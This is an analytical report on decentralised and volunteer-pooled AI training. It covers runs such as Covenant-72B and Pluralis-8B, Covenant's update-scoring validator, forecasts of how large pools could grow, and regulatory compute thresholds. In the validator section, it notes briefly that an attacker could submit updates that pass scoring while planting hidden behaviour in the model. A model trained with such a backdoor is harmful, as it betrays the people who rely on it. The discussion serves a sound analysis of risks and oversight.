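In one Google experiment that approximated churn, four copies of a 2-billion-parameter model trained throughout while up to twelve more joined and left on a simulated day-night cycle. With all twelve, the run finished in 62% of the usual time, and the model's text scores didn't drop. Ordinary training with the same extra machines took longer, at 80% of the usual time, because it had to stop and reorganise whenever machines joined or left.

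A 2-billion-parameter model trained with 16 copies instead of eight did as well on text, but its average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 33.6. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect larger models and more training data to reduce this drop. Neither their study nor the earlier one went beyond 16 copies, while a pool of home computers might need thousands. Rounding each number in the exchanged updates to 4 bits raised the model's loss by only 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

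*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post on Google DeepMind's website, reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. Connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s linked the regions. Data centres can get such connections without laying new cable, but these speeds are 33 to 83 times that of the 60 Mbit/s home uplink in Epoch AI's calculations. Google also controlled every site. The experiments are good evidence that distance and breakdowns are manageable, but they don't address the risk of cheating by strangers.

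### Early attempts with volunteers

Volunteers had helped to build neural networks well before these trials, most successfully in chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open project that began in 2018, copied the approach of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Volunteers' computers downloaded the current network, played games with it and uploaded the games to a central server, which used them to train the next version. In 2019 the program beat Stockfish, then the leading chess engine, in the final of a major computer chess championship.

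Each game was independent of the others, so the volunteers' machines did not need to communicate with one another, and the server did all the tightly coupled work. Leela is therefore strong evidence that pooled machines can generate training data, as in reinforcement learning, but the project did not test whether volunteers' machines could compute the updates together.

In 2020, Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev proposed Learning@home, which divides a neural network into many small "experts" on different people's computers. Each piece of data needs only a few experts, so the network can skip any that have gone offline. They tested the idea on small networks with artificial delays and failures. In 2021, a group of 40 volunteers used DeDLOC, a system by Diskin and colleagues, to train a small Bengali language model. Their computers calculated the model's gradients together over the internet.

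### From approved partners to anonymous ones

Later public runs were much larger. In the table, the computing for Consilience and Covenant-72B is calculated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters (billion) | Training tokens | Computing (FLOP) | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved partners |
| Psyche Consilience, 2025 | 40 | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved partners |
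| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Anyone with a suitable 24 GB card |

INTELLECT-1 came from Prime Intellect, a start-up that rents out and pools computing. The company's partners supplied up to 14 data-centre machines at once, each with eight H100 chips. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates. The machines were therefore computing 82% of the time.

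In 2025, Prime Intellect switched to reinforcement learning for INTELLECT-2 and opened the run to anyone with suitable hardware. Contributors' machines generated answers, and trusted machines used the scored answers to update the model, a division of labour much like Leela's. The run started from QwQ-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained.

Covenant-72B was trained from scratch in a run that anyone could join. Its developer, Covenant AI, ran it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own token. Lidin and colleagues describe it as the largest run of its kind up to March 2026, and the later Pluralis-8B used about a fifteenth as much computing. A frontier run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 2,000 times as much computing as Covenant-72B did.

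Each participant, or peer, needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. The peers were presumably companies or people renting servers, not owners of idle home computers. The system accepted updates from up to 20 peers per round, and from 16.9 on average, out of about 24 active peers. At least 70 different participant IDs contributed over the run.

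Peers trained for 20 minutes per round and exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. At the published batch size, this works out to a sustained speed of about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly an eighth of Folding@home's three-day peak by the native count. It took about 135 chips, compared with Folding@home's 280,000 graphics cards, though the training arithmetic was less precise.

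The peers probably had much faster connections than a home offers. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. Each peer sent one value in 64, using 14 bits for the value and its position, so an update for a model of this size is about 2 GB. Downloading 19 such updates in 70 seconds takes more than 4 Gbit/s, which is more than eight times the stated limit. The limits may have applied to each of a peer's eight chips separately.

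Covenant-72B was respectable by the standards of a few years earlier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in 2023 on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pooling, because Covenant-72B finished its training on a specially chosen blend of data that included instructions, code and mathematics. A large amount of computing also doesn't guarantee a good model. Consilience used nearly five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%.

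Token rewards attracted fewer peers than the schedule assumed. The organisers needed a longer run to reach their target number of training tokens, so partway through they held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps. The rewards attracted enough machines to finish the run, but not a large surplus at this hardware requirement.

### How Covenant scored strangers' updates

To check the updates it paid for, Covenant used a system called Gauntlet, in which a validator, a program outside the training itself, decides whose updates count:

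1. The system assigns each peer some training data. The peer trains for 30 steps and uploads its compressed update to online storage that the others can read.
2. The validator runs a few small batches of text through the model, applies one peer's update and runs them again. The peer's score depends on how far the loss falls.
3. The validator also compares the improvement on the peer's assigned data with the improvement on other data. An honest update should help more with the data that produced it. A peer whose update helps more with random data gets a negative score, since it may have copied someone else's work.
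4. Testing every peer this way in every round would take too long, so the validator tests a sample and keeps a running ranking, similar to the ratings of chess players. It also makes quick checks on all peers, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date.
5. All peers download the best-ranked updates and average them, after scaling each one by its size so that an abnormally large update can't dominate.

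This takes much less compute than BOINC's replication because the validator only has to run the model on a little text, not repeat the training. But the score measures whether an update helps and can't establish how the peer produced it. An attacker might design an update that lowers the loss on ordinary text while also teaching the model some hidden behaviour, which the score might not reveal. Peers also have to trust the validator.

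### Pluralis-8B

The run that most resembles volunteer computing is Pluralis-8B, which the start-up Pluralis conducted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the run and its software. Covenant's peers each held the whole model, whereas Pluralis divided its model by layers into seven stages, so each graphics card had to hold only one. Several nodes held copies of each stage, and every 20 steps they averaged a twentieth of their parameters in the background.

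The run opened to the public after the first 5,000 of its 60,000 steps. Over the following five weeks, 330 contributor nodes from 176 operators took part. The run was capped at 60 contributor nodes at a time and reached that limit within two days. Contributors' nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, so the average visit lasted roughly three days. Training continued despite this turnover, and when a large group left at once around step 40,000, the loss recovered within a few thousand steps.

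Contributors could serve only the five middle stages, and Pluralis, the operator, supplied all 24 nodes for the first and last stages. Together those nodes had 30% of the pool's rated speed. Pluralis also ran four nodes in each middle stage, and only its own nodes did the averaging, because a home machine that disconnected during a round would have ruined the result for the others. If these 20 middle-stage nodes were as fast as those in the first stage, Pluralis provided about 56% of the rated speed. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised, although they hope to remove the need for an operator.

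**Demand.** Pluralis received 3.3 million requests to join and turned down 99.98% of them, mostly because the run was full. That total exaggerates the demand because the requests came from only 612 clients, counted by internet address, with an average of more than 5,000 requests each. Pluralis admitted 208 of these clients at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours. Folding@home gained over 400,000 devices in two weeks in 2020, but it accepted almost any computer and the pandemic motivated people to join. The 612 clients show that some owners of powerful cards will join an AI run, but they are too few to give a good estimate of how large a pool could be.

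Limiting entry probably helped keep the run stable. Pluralis admitted new nodes gradually because a burst of arrivals could have disrupted the shared directory that nodes use to find each other. Folding@home had no such limit in 2020, and the rush of volunteers overwhelmed its servers.

Each contributor's machine needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of 200 Mbit/s and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The RTX 4090 and 5090, both gaming cards, made up 55% of the nodes. Another 22% used the L40S, a data-centre card, and the rest used workstation cards. The median node had 504 GB of main memory, while a gaming computer usually has 16 or 32 GB. Many of these cards were therefore probably in servers, perhaps rented ones, rather than in homes. The run shows that consumer cards can train a model together over the internet, but it doesn't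 show that ordinary home computers can.

**Speed.** The whole Pluralis-8B run took 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP over 40 days, an average of 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Folding@home's three-day peak by the native count was about 60 times higher, but it used 280,000 graphics cards, while Pluralis-8B had about 104 nodes at a time. Each Pluralis node was therefore about 50 times as fast as the average card in the Folding@home estimate. Newer hardware and 16-bit arithmetic account for much of this difference. At its average speed, the Pluralis pool would need about 3,600 years for a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP.

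Faster connections made no difference above the minimum of 200 Mbit/s, but nodes with the longest delays completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest. Part of that gap came from differences in graphics cards, because the L40S did the most work of any card model and was concentrated among the nodes with short delays. In the middle stages, graphics cards were busy only 42% to 50% of the time, compared with 87% in the first stage, which Pluralis ran alone.

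### What the 63% leaves out

Avraham and colleagues report that training Pluralis-8B on assorted graphics cards connected over the internet was 63% as efficient as training on a central cluster. They measured efficiency by dividing the tokens processed per second by the combined rated speed of the cards, which gave 4.2 tokens per trillion FLOP. They compared this with a published result for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, on a cluster of H100s.

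The figure measures how fast the pool processed text, not how much the model learned from it. Pluralis's 100-fold compression restricted the model's activations to about 51 independent directions out of 5,120. A model restricted this way might learn less from each token. If it needed 20% more tokens to reach the same quality, the pool's real efficiency would be about 53%.

A second comparison, of model quality, doesn't settle this either. Pluralis trained a reference model on the same data in a central cluster, and its loss was slightly lower than that of the public run. Both runs used the same compression and partial averaging, so any damage from these would appear in both models. The small gap is good evidence that churn, mixed hardware and failed exchanges did little harm, but it doesn't measure the harm from compression. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 steps, less than half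 the length of the public run, which covered only 39% of its planned learning-rate schedule.

The team tested the limits of this tolerance with a model of about a billion parameters. Training still worked when some nodes did ten times as much work as others. It slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed each averaging round, and recovered once the faulty nodes had left. So in the public run, nodes that failed two rounds out of three shut themselves down.

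The last stage limited the speed of the whole pipeline. Pluralis could have added more of its own nodes there, but it chose not to because more copies of the stage would have diverged further from each other and slowed the learning. Unlike BOINC, which can give work to every host that joins, a training pool of this design cannot always make good use of additional machines.

### Judging developers' own demonstrations

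Everyone who ran these trials had an interest in the outcome. Covenant AI's run took place on a network whose token gains value if people believe in the network. Pluralis wants to build models whose complete weights no participant can extract, so that the contributors keep the models' commercial value. Google has less at stake in public pools, but it wants to spread its own training across more sites.

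Covenant AI has a stake in the result, but one completed run is enough to show that strangers can train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Covenant AI published the model's weights, so anyone can repeat the benchmarks, and the blockchain keeps a public record of the IDs used to take part.

The number of independent participants is harder to establish. Lidin and colleagues call their count of 70 a minimum because an ID can pass to a new owner, but the true number could be lower if one owner held several IDs. A smooth run also does not show that the defences work, since it may not have attracted a capable attacker. Covenant's scoring was tested only against the people who happened to join. Inviting people to corrupt the model and paying those who succeeded would be a stronger test.

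Comparisons of efficiency deserve the most caution, because the developer chooses the baseline. Douillard, for example, compares 88% useful time for Google's new system with 27% for ordinary training. The 27% figure is for software that can't continue on the surviving chips after a failure. In the technical paper's tests, ordinary training with software that can continue reached 58%.

A single successful run also gives little evidence of cost or of how often similar attempts fail. A more informative trial of a pool like Pluralis-8B would train an uncompressed model on the same data in a data centre, complete both training schedules, and compare the total cost of reaching the same quality, including the cost of the machines the organiser supplied.

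## Forecasts of how large a pooled AI network could become

The largest pooled training runs so far have had at most a few hundred participants. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues called for a precise estimate of how much computing a pool could gather but did not produce one. In December 2025, Epoch AI published the most detailed attempt. Some of its arithmetic is inconsistent, but its main conclusion, that pools won't catch up with the leading companies this decade, holds up well.

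### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI looked for upper limits in three places:

- **Folding@home.** Its highest published speed was 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A network that held this speed for 100 days would do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4.
- **Bitcoin.** Its mining infrastructure was worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could do a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.
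- **Existing AI chips.** The world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. Many of the rest might be idle for long periods, though Epoch AI did not estimate how many.

Epoch AI concluded from the first two factors that the largest training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If training runs also became longer, the networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as before.

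Epoch AI also estimated how large a training run known methods could support over an internet connection, starting from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter run. Halving the bits per entry and sending a quarter of the entries would allow a model eight times as large. Training data should grow in proportion to the model, so the compute would grow 64-fold. Running the exchanges at the same time as computation would allow another fourfold increase, to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

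Covenant-72B provides a partial test of this forecast. The model was 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1, and its training run spent much less of its time exchanging data, so the forecast for model size was about right. But it was trained on only slightly more text, so the computing used grew eightfold instead of roughly fiftyfold. Evidently, a shortage of machines limited the pool before bandwidth did.

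### The starting point of the 30 to 3,000 range

Epoch AI puts the speed of the largest active network, which is training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Folding@home's peak was only 2.7 times that. A gigawatt site, at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s in training by Epoch AI's figures, is about 330 times as fast as the Covenant-72B network. Neither ratio matches the published range.

The range does fit a network about a tenth as fast, which is roughly the speed that Covenant-72B's published settings imply. With all 20 places filled, each round processed about 236 million tokens in 1,270 seconds, which works out to 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Folding@home's peak is 30 times that speed, and the gigawatt site is about 3,750 times as fast as Covenant-72B.

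The larger figure may be the result of a misplaced power of ten. Or someone may have entered a rated speed instead of a training speed, since the figure is close to the combined rated 8-bit speed of the chips of Covenant's active peers. The error doesn't affect the two upper limits, because Epoch AI calculated them without reference to any existing training network, but it does mean that the pools of 2025 were much further behind the big data centres than the stated factor of 300.

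A second inconsistency is between the growth rate and how long it could last. Epoch AI put the growth of pooled training at about 20 times a year and suggested that this pace could last three to six years. But at that rate, a network would grow 30-fold in 14 months and 3,000-fold in less than three years. Three to six years would fit growth of about four times a year.

The conclusion about catching up still holds after both corrections. If pooled runs grew 20-fold a year, they would reach the Bitcoin limit of 3 × 10^27 FLOP around the second half of 2028. By then, frontier runs growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would use about 4 × 10^28 FLOP.

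### Repeating the surge of 2020 with current cards

The Folding@home figure is too high for 2020 because it uses the project's more generous count, which includes many machines that had probably left. The stricter count, limited to machines active in the previous three days, reached about 0.53 exaflops. Sustaining that rate for 100 days would give 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Even this estimate assumes constant output, although the network began shrinking within weeks.

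As a guide to a future pool, though, the same figure could be too low, because graphics cards have improved so much. On 25 March 2020 the project counted about 436,000 cards. An RTX 4090, a top gaming card of 2022, is rated at 165 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. During the best stretch of Pluralis-8B, according to Avraham and colleagues, the pool put 24.2% of its rated speed into useful work. If 436,000 people joined with such cards and matched that utilisation, then in 100 days they would do

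436,000 × 1.65 × 10^14 × 0.24 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is seven times Epoch AI's figure for Folding@home. Even the 24% may be slightly high, because Pluralis's own machines in the first and last stages raised the average. In the middle stages, where all the contributors worked, utilisation was between 18.6% and 22.4%.

The larger problem is the assumption that everyone who joins has a top-end GPU and leaves it running. The table applies the main downward adjustments one at a time.

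| Step | Factor | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 436,000 cards at 24% utilisation | | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Count only cards active within three days | 0.64 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Available 62% of the time | 0.62 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Has at least 24 GB of graphics memory | 0.03 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Loss of quality from training separate copies | 1 ÷ 2.3 | 8 × 10^23 |

The last line is less than twice the computing of Covenant-72B, which needed only about 20 participants at a time.

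The estimate depends most on memory, and the 3% share of cards with enough memory is a guess based on surveys of gamers. Volunteers probably own better cards than the average gamer. If 10% of their cards had enough memory, the pool would do 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP before accounting for the loss of quality. The first two discounts may also overlap a little, since a card that has returned work within three days is probably switched on more of the time than most.

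The loss of quality is the least certain step. Epoch AI reads Google's DiLoCo results as showing that going from one copy of a model to eight is like losing a third of the computing, so that the run needs 1.5 times as much. It extends this to 10,000 copies by applying the same factor for every eightfold increase:

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6.

The pool in the table would need fewer copies. After the memory step, about 5,200 cards would be working at a time. A model suited to that much computing would have around 120 billion parameters and fill about 80 cards, so the pool would hold 65 copies and the penalty would be about 2.3. The study that Epoch AI relied on compared at most eight copies, so penalties for more copies are extrapolations. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss from eight copies was closer to a quarter than a third, and a loss of a quarter would make the penalty at 10,000 copies 3.6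 instead of 6.

### What Bitcoin's $30 billion would buy

Epoch AI based its valuation on figures from the mining company IREN, which told investors in November 2024 that each exahash per second cost about $30 million to build. Machines accounted for $18.9 million, and buildings and electrical equipment for $11.3 million. At that rate, building the Bitcoin network's 943 exahashes per second new would cost $28 billion. About $18 billion of that would go to mining ASICs, which can't be used to train AI models.

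The next step, converting a gigawatt to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, looks sound, though the figure may be low. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives 5 × 10^28 FLOP for ten gigawatts of chips running for 100 days, or 5 × 10^27 per gigawatt. Colossus 2, which has newer chips, could do nearly 8 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time with slightly less than a gigawatt.

But a gigawatt data centre has fast cables between its chips. The same $30 billion spent by thousands of separate owners would buy less training. At the 63% efficiency that Pluralis reported, 3 × 10^27 FLOP would fall to about 1.9 × 10^27, before any loss of quality from separate copies. Small owners would probably also pay more for each chip.

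Funding is a harder problem. Miners built their network because mining earned them money, about $42 million a day at the end of 2024. A training network has no such income until people want its token or pay to use its models. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total by 2025, a two-hundredth of the amount assumed in Epoch AI's comparison.

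Ethereum, which Epoch AI left out, is a closer precedent because its miners owned graphics cards. Their roughly 20 million cards had a combined rated speed of 120 to 400 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. At 24% utilisation for 100 days, they could have done 2.5 to 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Dealers and cloud companies thought 5% to 20% of the cards suited AI work, which reduces the range to 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Ethereum had to pay miners $18 billion in one year to keep those cards running.

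Existing AI chips could supply a pooled network with the most compute. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 195,000 H100s at 30% utilisation, or 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the share needed for such a run is shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI developers together probably used less than half of the stock at the end of 2025. However, the owners of the rest can already rent out spare hours for ordinary money, so a pool would have to pay more than the rental market does or accept the hours that nobody else wants.

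### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI's growth rate of 20 times a year comes from a 600,000-fold rise since 2020. Dividing the largest runs of 2025 by 600,000 gives a starting point of at most about 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in an hour, and growth from such a small base is easy. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, described the fast growth as the main lesson of Epoch's article, but also stressed that pooled runs were still about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs.

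The runs of 2026 have fallen far short of twentyfold annual growth. The largest run completed by the end of 2025, Consilience, used 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so growth at that pace would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about two thirds more than Consilience, and Pluralis-8B was a much smaller run.

Covenant-72B's training was also slower overall than its speed during each round suggests. Templar, as the project was then called, launched the run on 12 September 2025. It announced the finished model on 10 March 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The computing averages 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s over those six months, less than half the speed that the run's 20 places could sustain. The gap is another reason not to multiply a pool's best speed by 100 days, although some of it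 is time spent on fine-tuning and testing after the main run.

Cruz's later announcement, *Orion-100B*, describes an early training run for a model of 100 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced, which is true only of the model's size. The run used 48 A100s, data-centre chips from 2020, in five American data centres. At the reported 30% utilisation, these chips would do about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and would need more than three years to match the computing used to train Covenant-72B.

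The other is the trillion-parameter run in BlockEden.xyz's headline, planned for the network that trained Covenant-72B. If every token passed through all the parameters, a run with the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 47 years at 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A mixture-of-experts model would need several times less compute, but the network would still have to become far larger, and there has been no sign of a finished model.

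One slow year doesn't show that the trend has ended, since a single large run could restore it. But a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did. Pools would take five and a half years to close that gap if they grew 20-fold a year and the frontier grew fivefold, and they would never close it if they grew no faster than the frontier.

A pool might need only 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of 10^27, to match the computing used for many leading models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a statement by Anthropic that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that the company's largest models could still have used more. Equal computing would not be enough to match the models themselves. Transformer's *Where have the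 really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies spend much of their computing on experiments to find the best training recipe. A pool would have to run its own experiments or use public recipes.

### The case for much larger pools

Start-ups that build training networks think volunteer networks are the wrong comparison. Long, of Pluralis, accepts that volunteers can't compete. He noted in 2024 that Folding@home's peak computing power was about a hundredth of what Meta's planned H100 purchases that year would provide. *GPT@home*, an essay by the start-up Gensyn, similarly concedes that volunteers bear all the costs themselves, which limits how many take part.

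Long and Gensyn both argue that payment removes the limit. Long compares electricity use, since Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point operations. Bitcoin drew an average of about 17 GW in 2022, roughly 70 times the 0.24 GW or so that Meta's 350,000 H100s would draw. Gensyn adds that a token can give the largest rewards to the earliest contributors, when a network is small and most needs them, and then reduce the rewards over time.

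The electricity comparison is now much weaker. Bitcoin still draws about 18 GW, but a single AI site now draws nearly 1 GW, so the ratio has fallen from 70 to about 19. All the world's AI chips together very probably use more power than Bitcoin does. Gensyn's other example, that Ethereum used 70 terawatt-hours a year at its peak, implies 8 GW, more than twice McDonald's estimate of 3.3 GW. A training pool would also need customers, which Ethereum's miners did not, and Gensyn itself warns that a token can attract supply without creating any demand.

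Long argues that a small pool could attract demand by starting with models that are useful without being the best, such as image generators for one industry or versions of open models with political censorship removed, and grow from there. He also argues that training costs matter little, because users flock to the best model and a pool that trained it could recover the cost of even a very inefficient run. Home machines need no separate cooling, and a pool could use cheap power in places too small for a data centre.

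The first argument seems reasonable, and the specialised models he describes don't need a frontier training run. The second depends on the pool being larger than any company's cluster, which is disputed. If the pool is smaller and less efficient, it won't have the best model to sell. Kryś and colleagues also point out that large companies can quickly adopt any method that improves scattered training, so pools can't expect a lasting technical lead. Cheap power favours pools less than it seems, because Bitcoin miners looked for it too and most of the industry ended up in large sites.

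Frontier training runs are also growing, and Gensyn expects them to reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 if past trends hold. A pool with as much capital as Bitcoin's network, by Epoch AI's valuation, would need to be nearly 70 times larger to support a run of that size.

### Legal thresholds

A pool could matter to regulators long before it caught up. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and gives its provider extra duties. California's law on frontier AI applies above 10^26 FLOP. The table compares these thresholds with the estimates so far, leaving out quality losses because the thresholds are based only on computing.

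| Estimate for a 100-day run | FLOP | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge of 2020 repeated, 3% to 10% of cards suitable | 2 to 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Folding@home in 2020, stricter count | 5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Folding@home in 2020, Epoch AI's figure | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Ethereum's cards, 5% to 20% suitable | 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Possibly |
| Surge of 2020 with a top card for everyone | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
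| Bitcoin's capital spent on AI chips, Epoch AI's figure | 3 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

Volunteers alone would probably stay below both lines, but a small number of well-equipped participants could cross the European one. Covenant's 20 peers, with eight B200s each, sustained 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 14 times that rate, or about 290 such peers. Reaching 10^26 would take about 2,900. Either network would be large for 2026 but would use a tiny fraction of the world's chips. The European line is therefore the one a pool is most likely to cross in the next few years, and the main obstacle is money.

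Such a model would be far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, used about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It also projected that around 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Many ordinary companies would probably have crossed either threshold before a pool did.

### What follows for oversight

Kryś and colleagues expect computing to remain a useful policy tool for governments. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but a large run still needs as many, so the biggest companies should stay ahead and export controls on chips should keep their value. They worry more about the level below the frontier, where capable models could spread to many more people and officials would find it harder to detect or stop a run. The same methods could help a developer split a large run among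 several cloud companies so that none of them notices its size. They recommend better ways of detecting this, including checks on who rents chips, and more research on how societies can withstand the spread of AI capabilities.

They don't assume that governments need to restrict pools. Intervention may be unnecessary if pooled models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime. The estimates above suggest that a wide gap is likely for the rest of the decade, at least for the main training run. Reinforcement learning could narrow that gap, and Transformer warns that it could also make large runs harder to monitor, although Erdil cautioned that this kind of training was still poorly understood.

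Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that rules which depend on finding large data centres can't reach models small enough for a pool to train. Current pools do have people whom officials could contact. Every machine in Pluralis-8B had to regularly renew a signed credential from a server the company ran, so Avraham and colleagues could remove a participant by declining to renew it. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant's peers exchanged updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, a large American internet company. A network of any size would be harder to stop if direct exchanges between its members replaced both the server and the rented storage.
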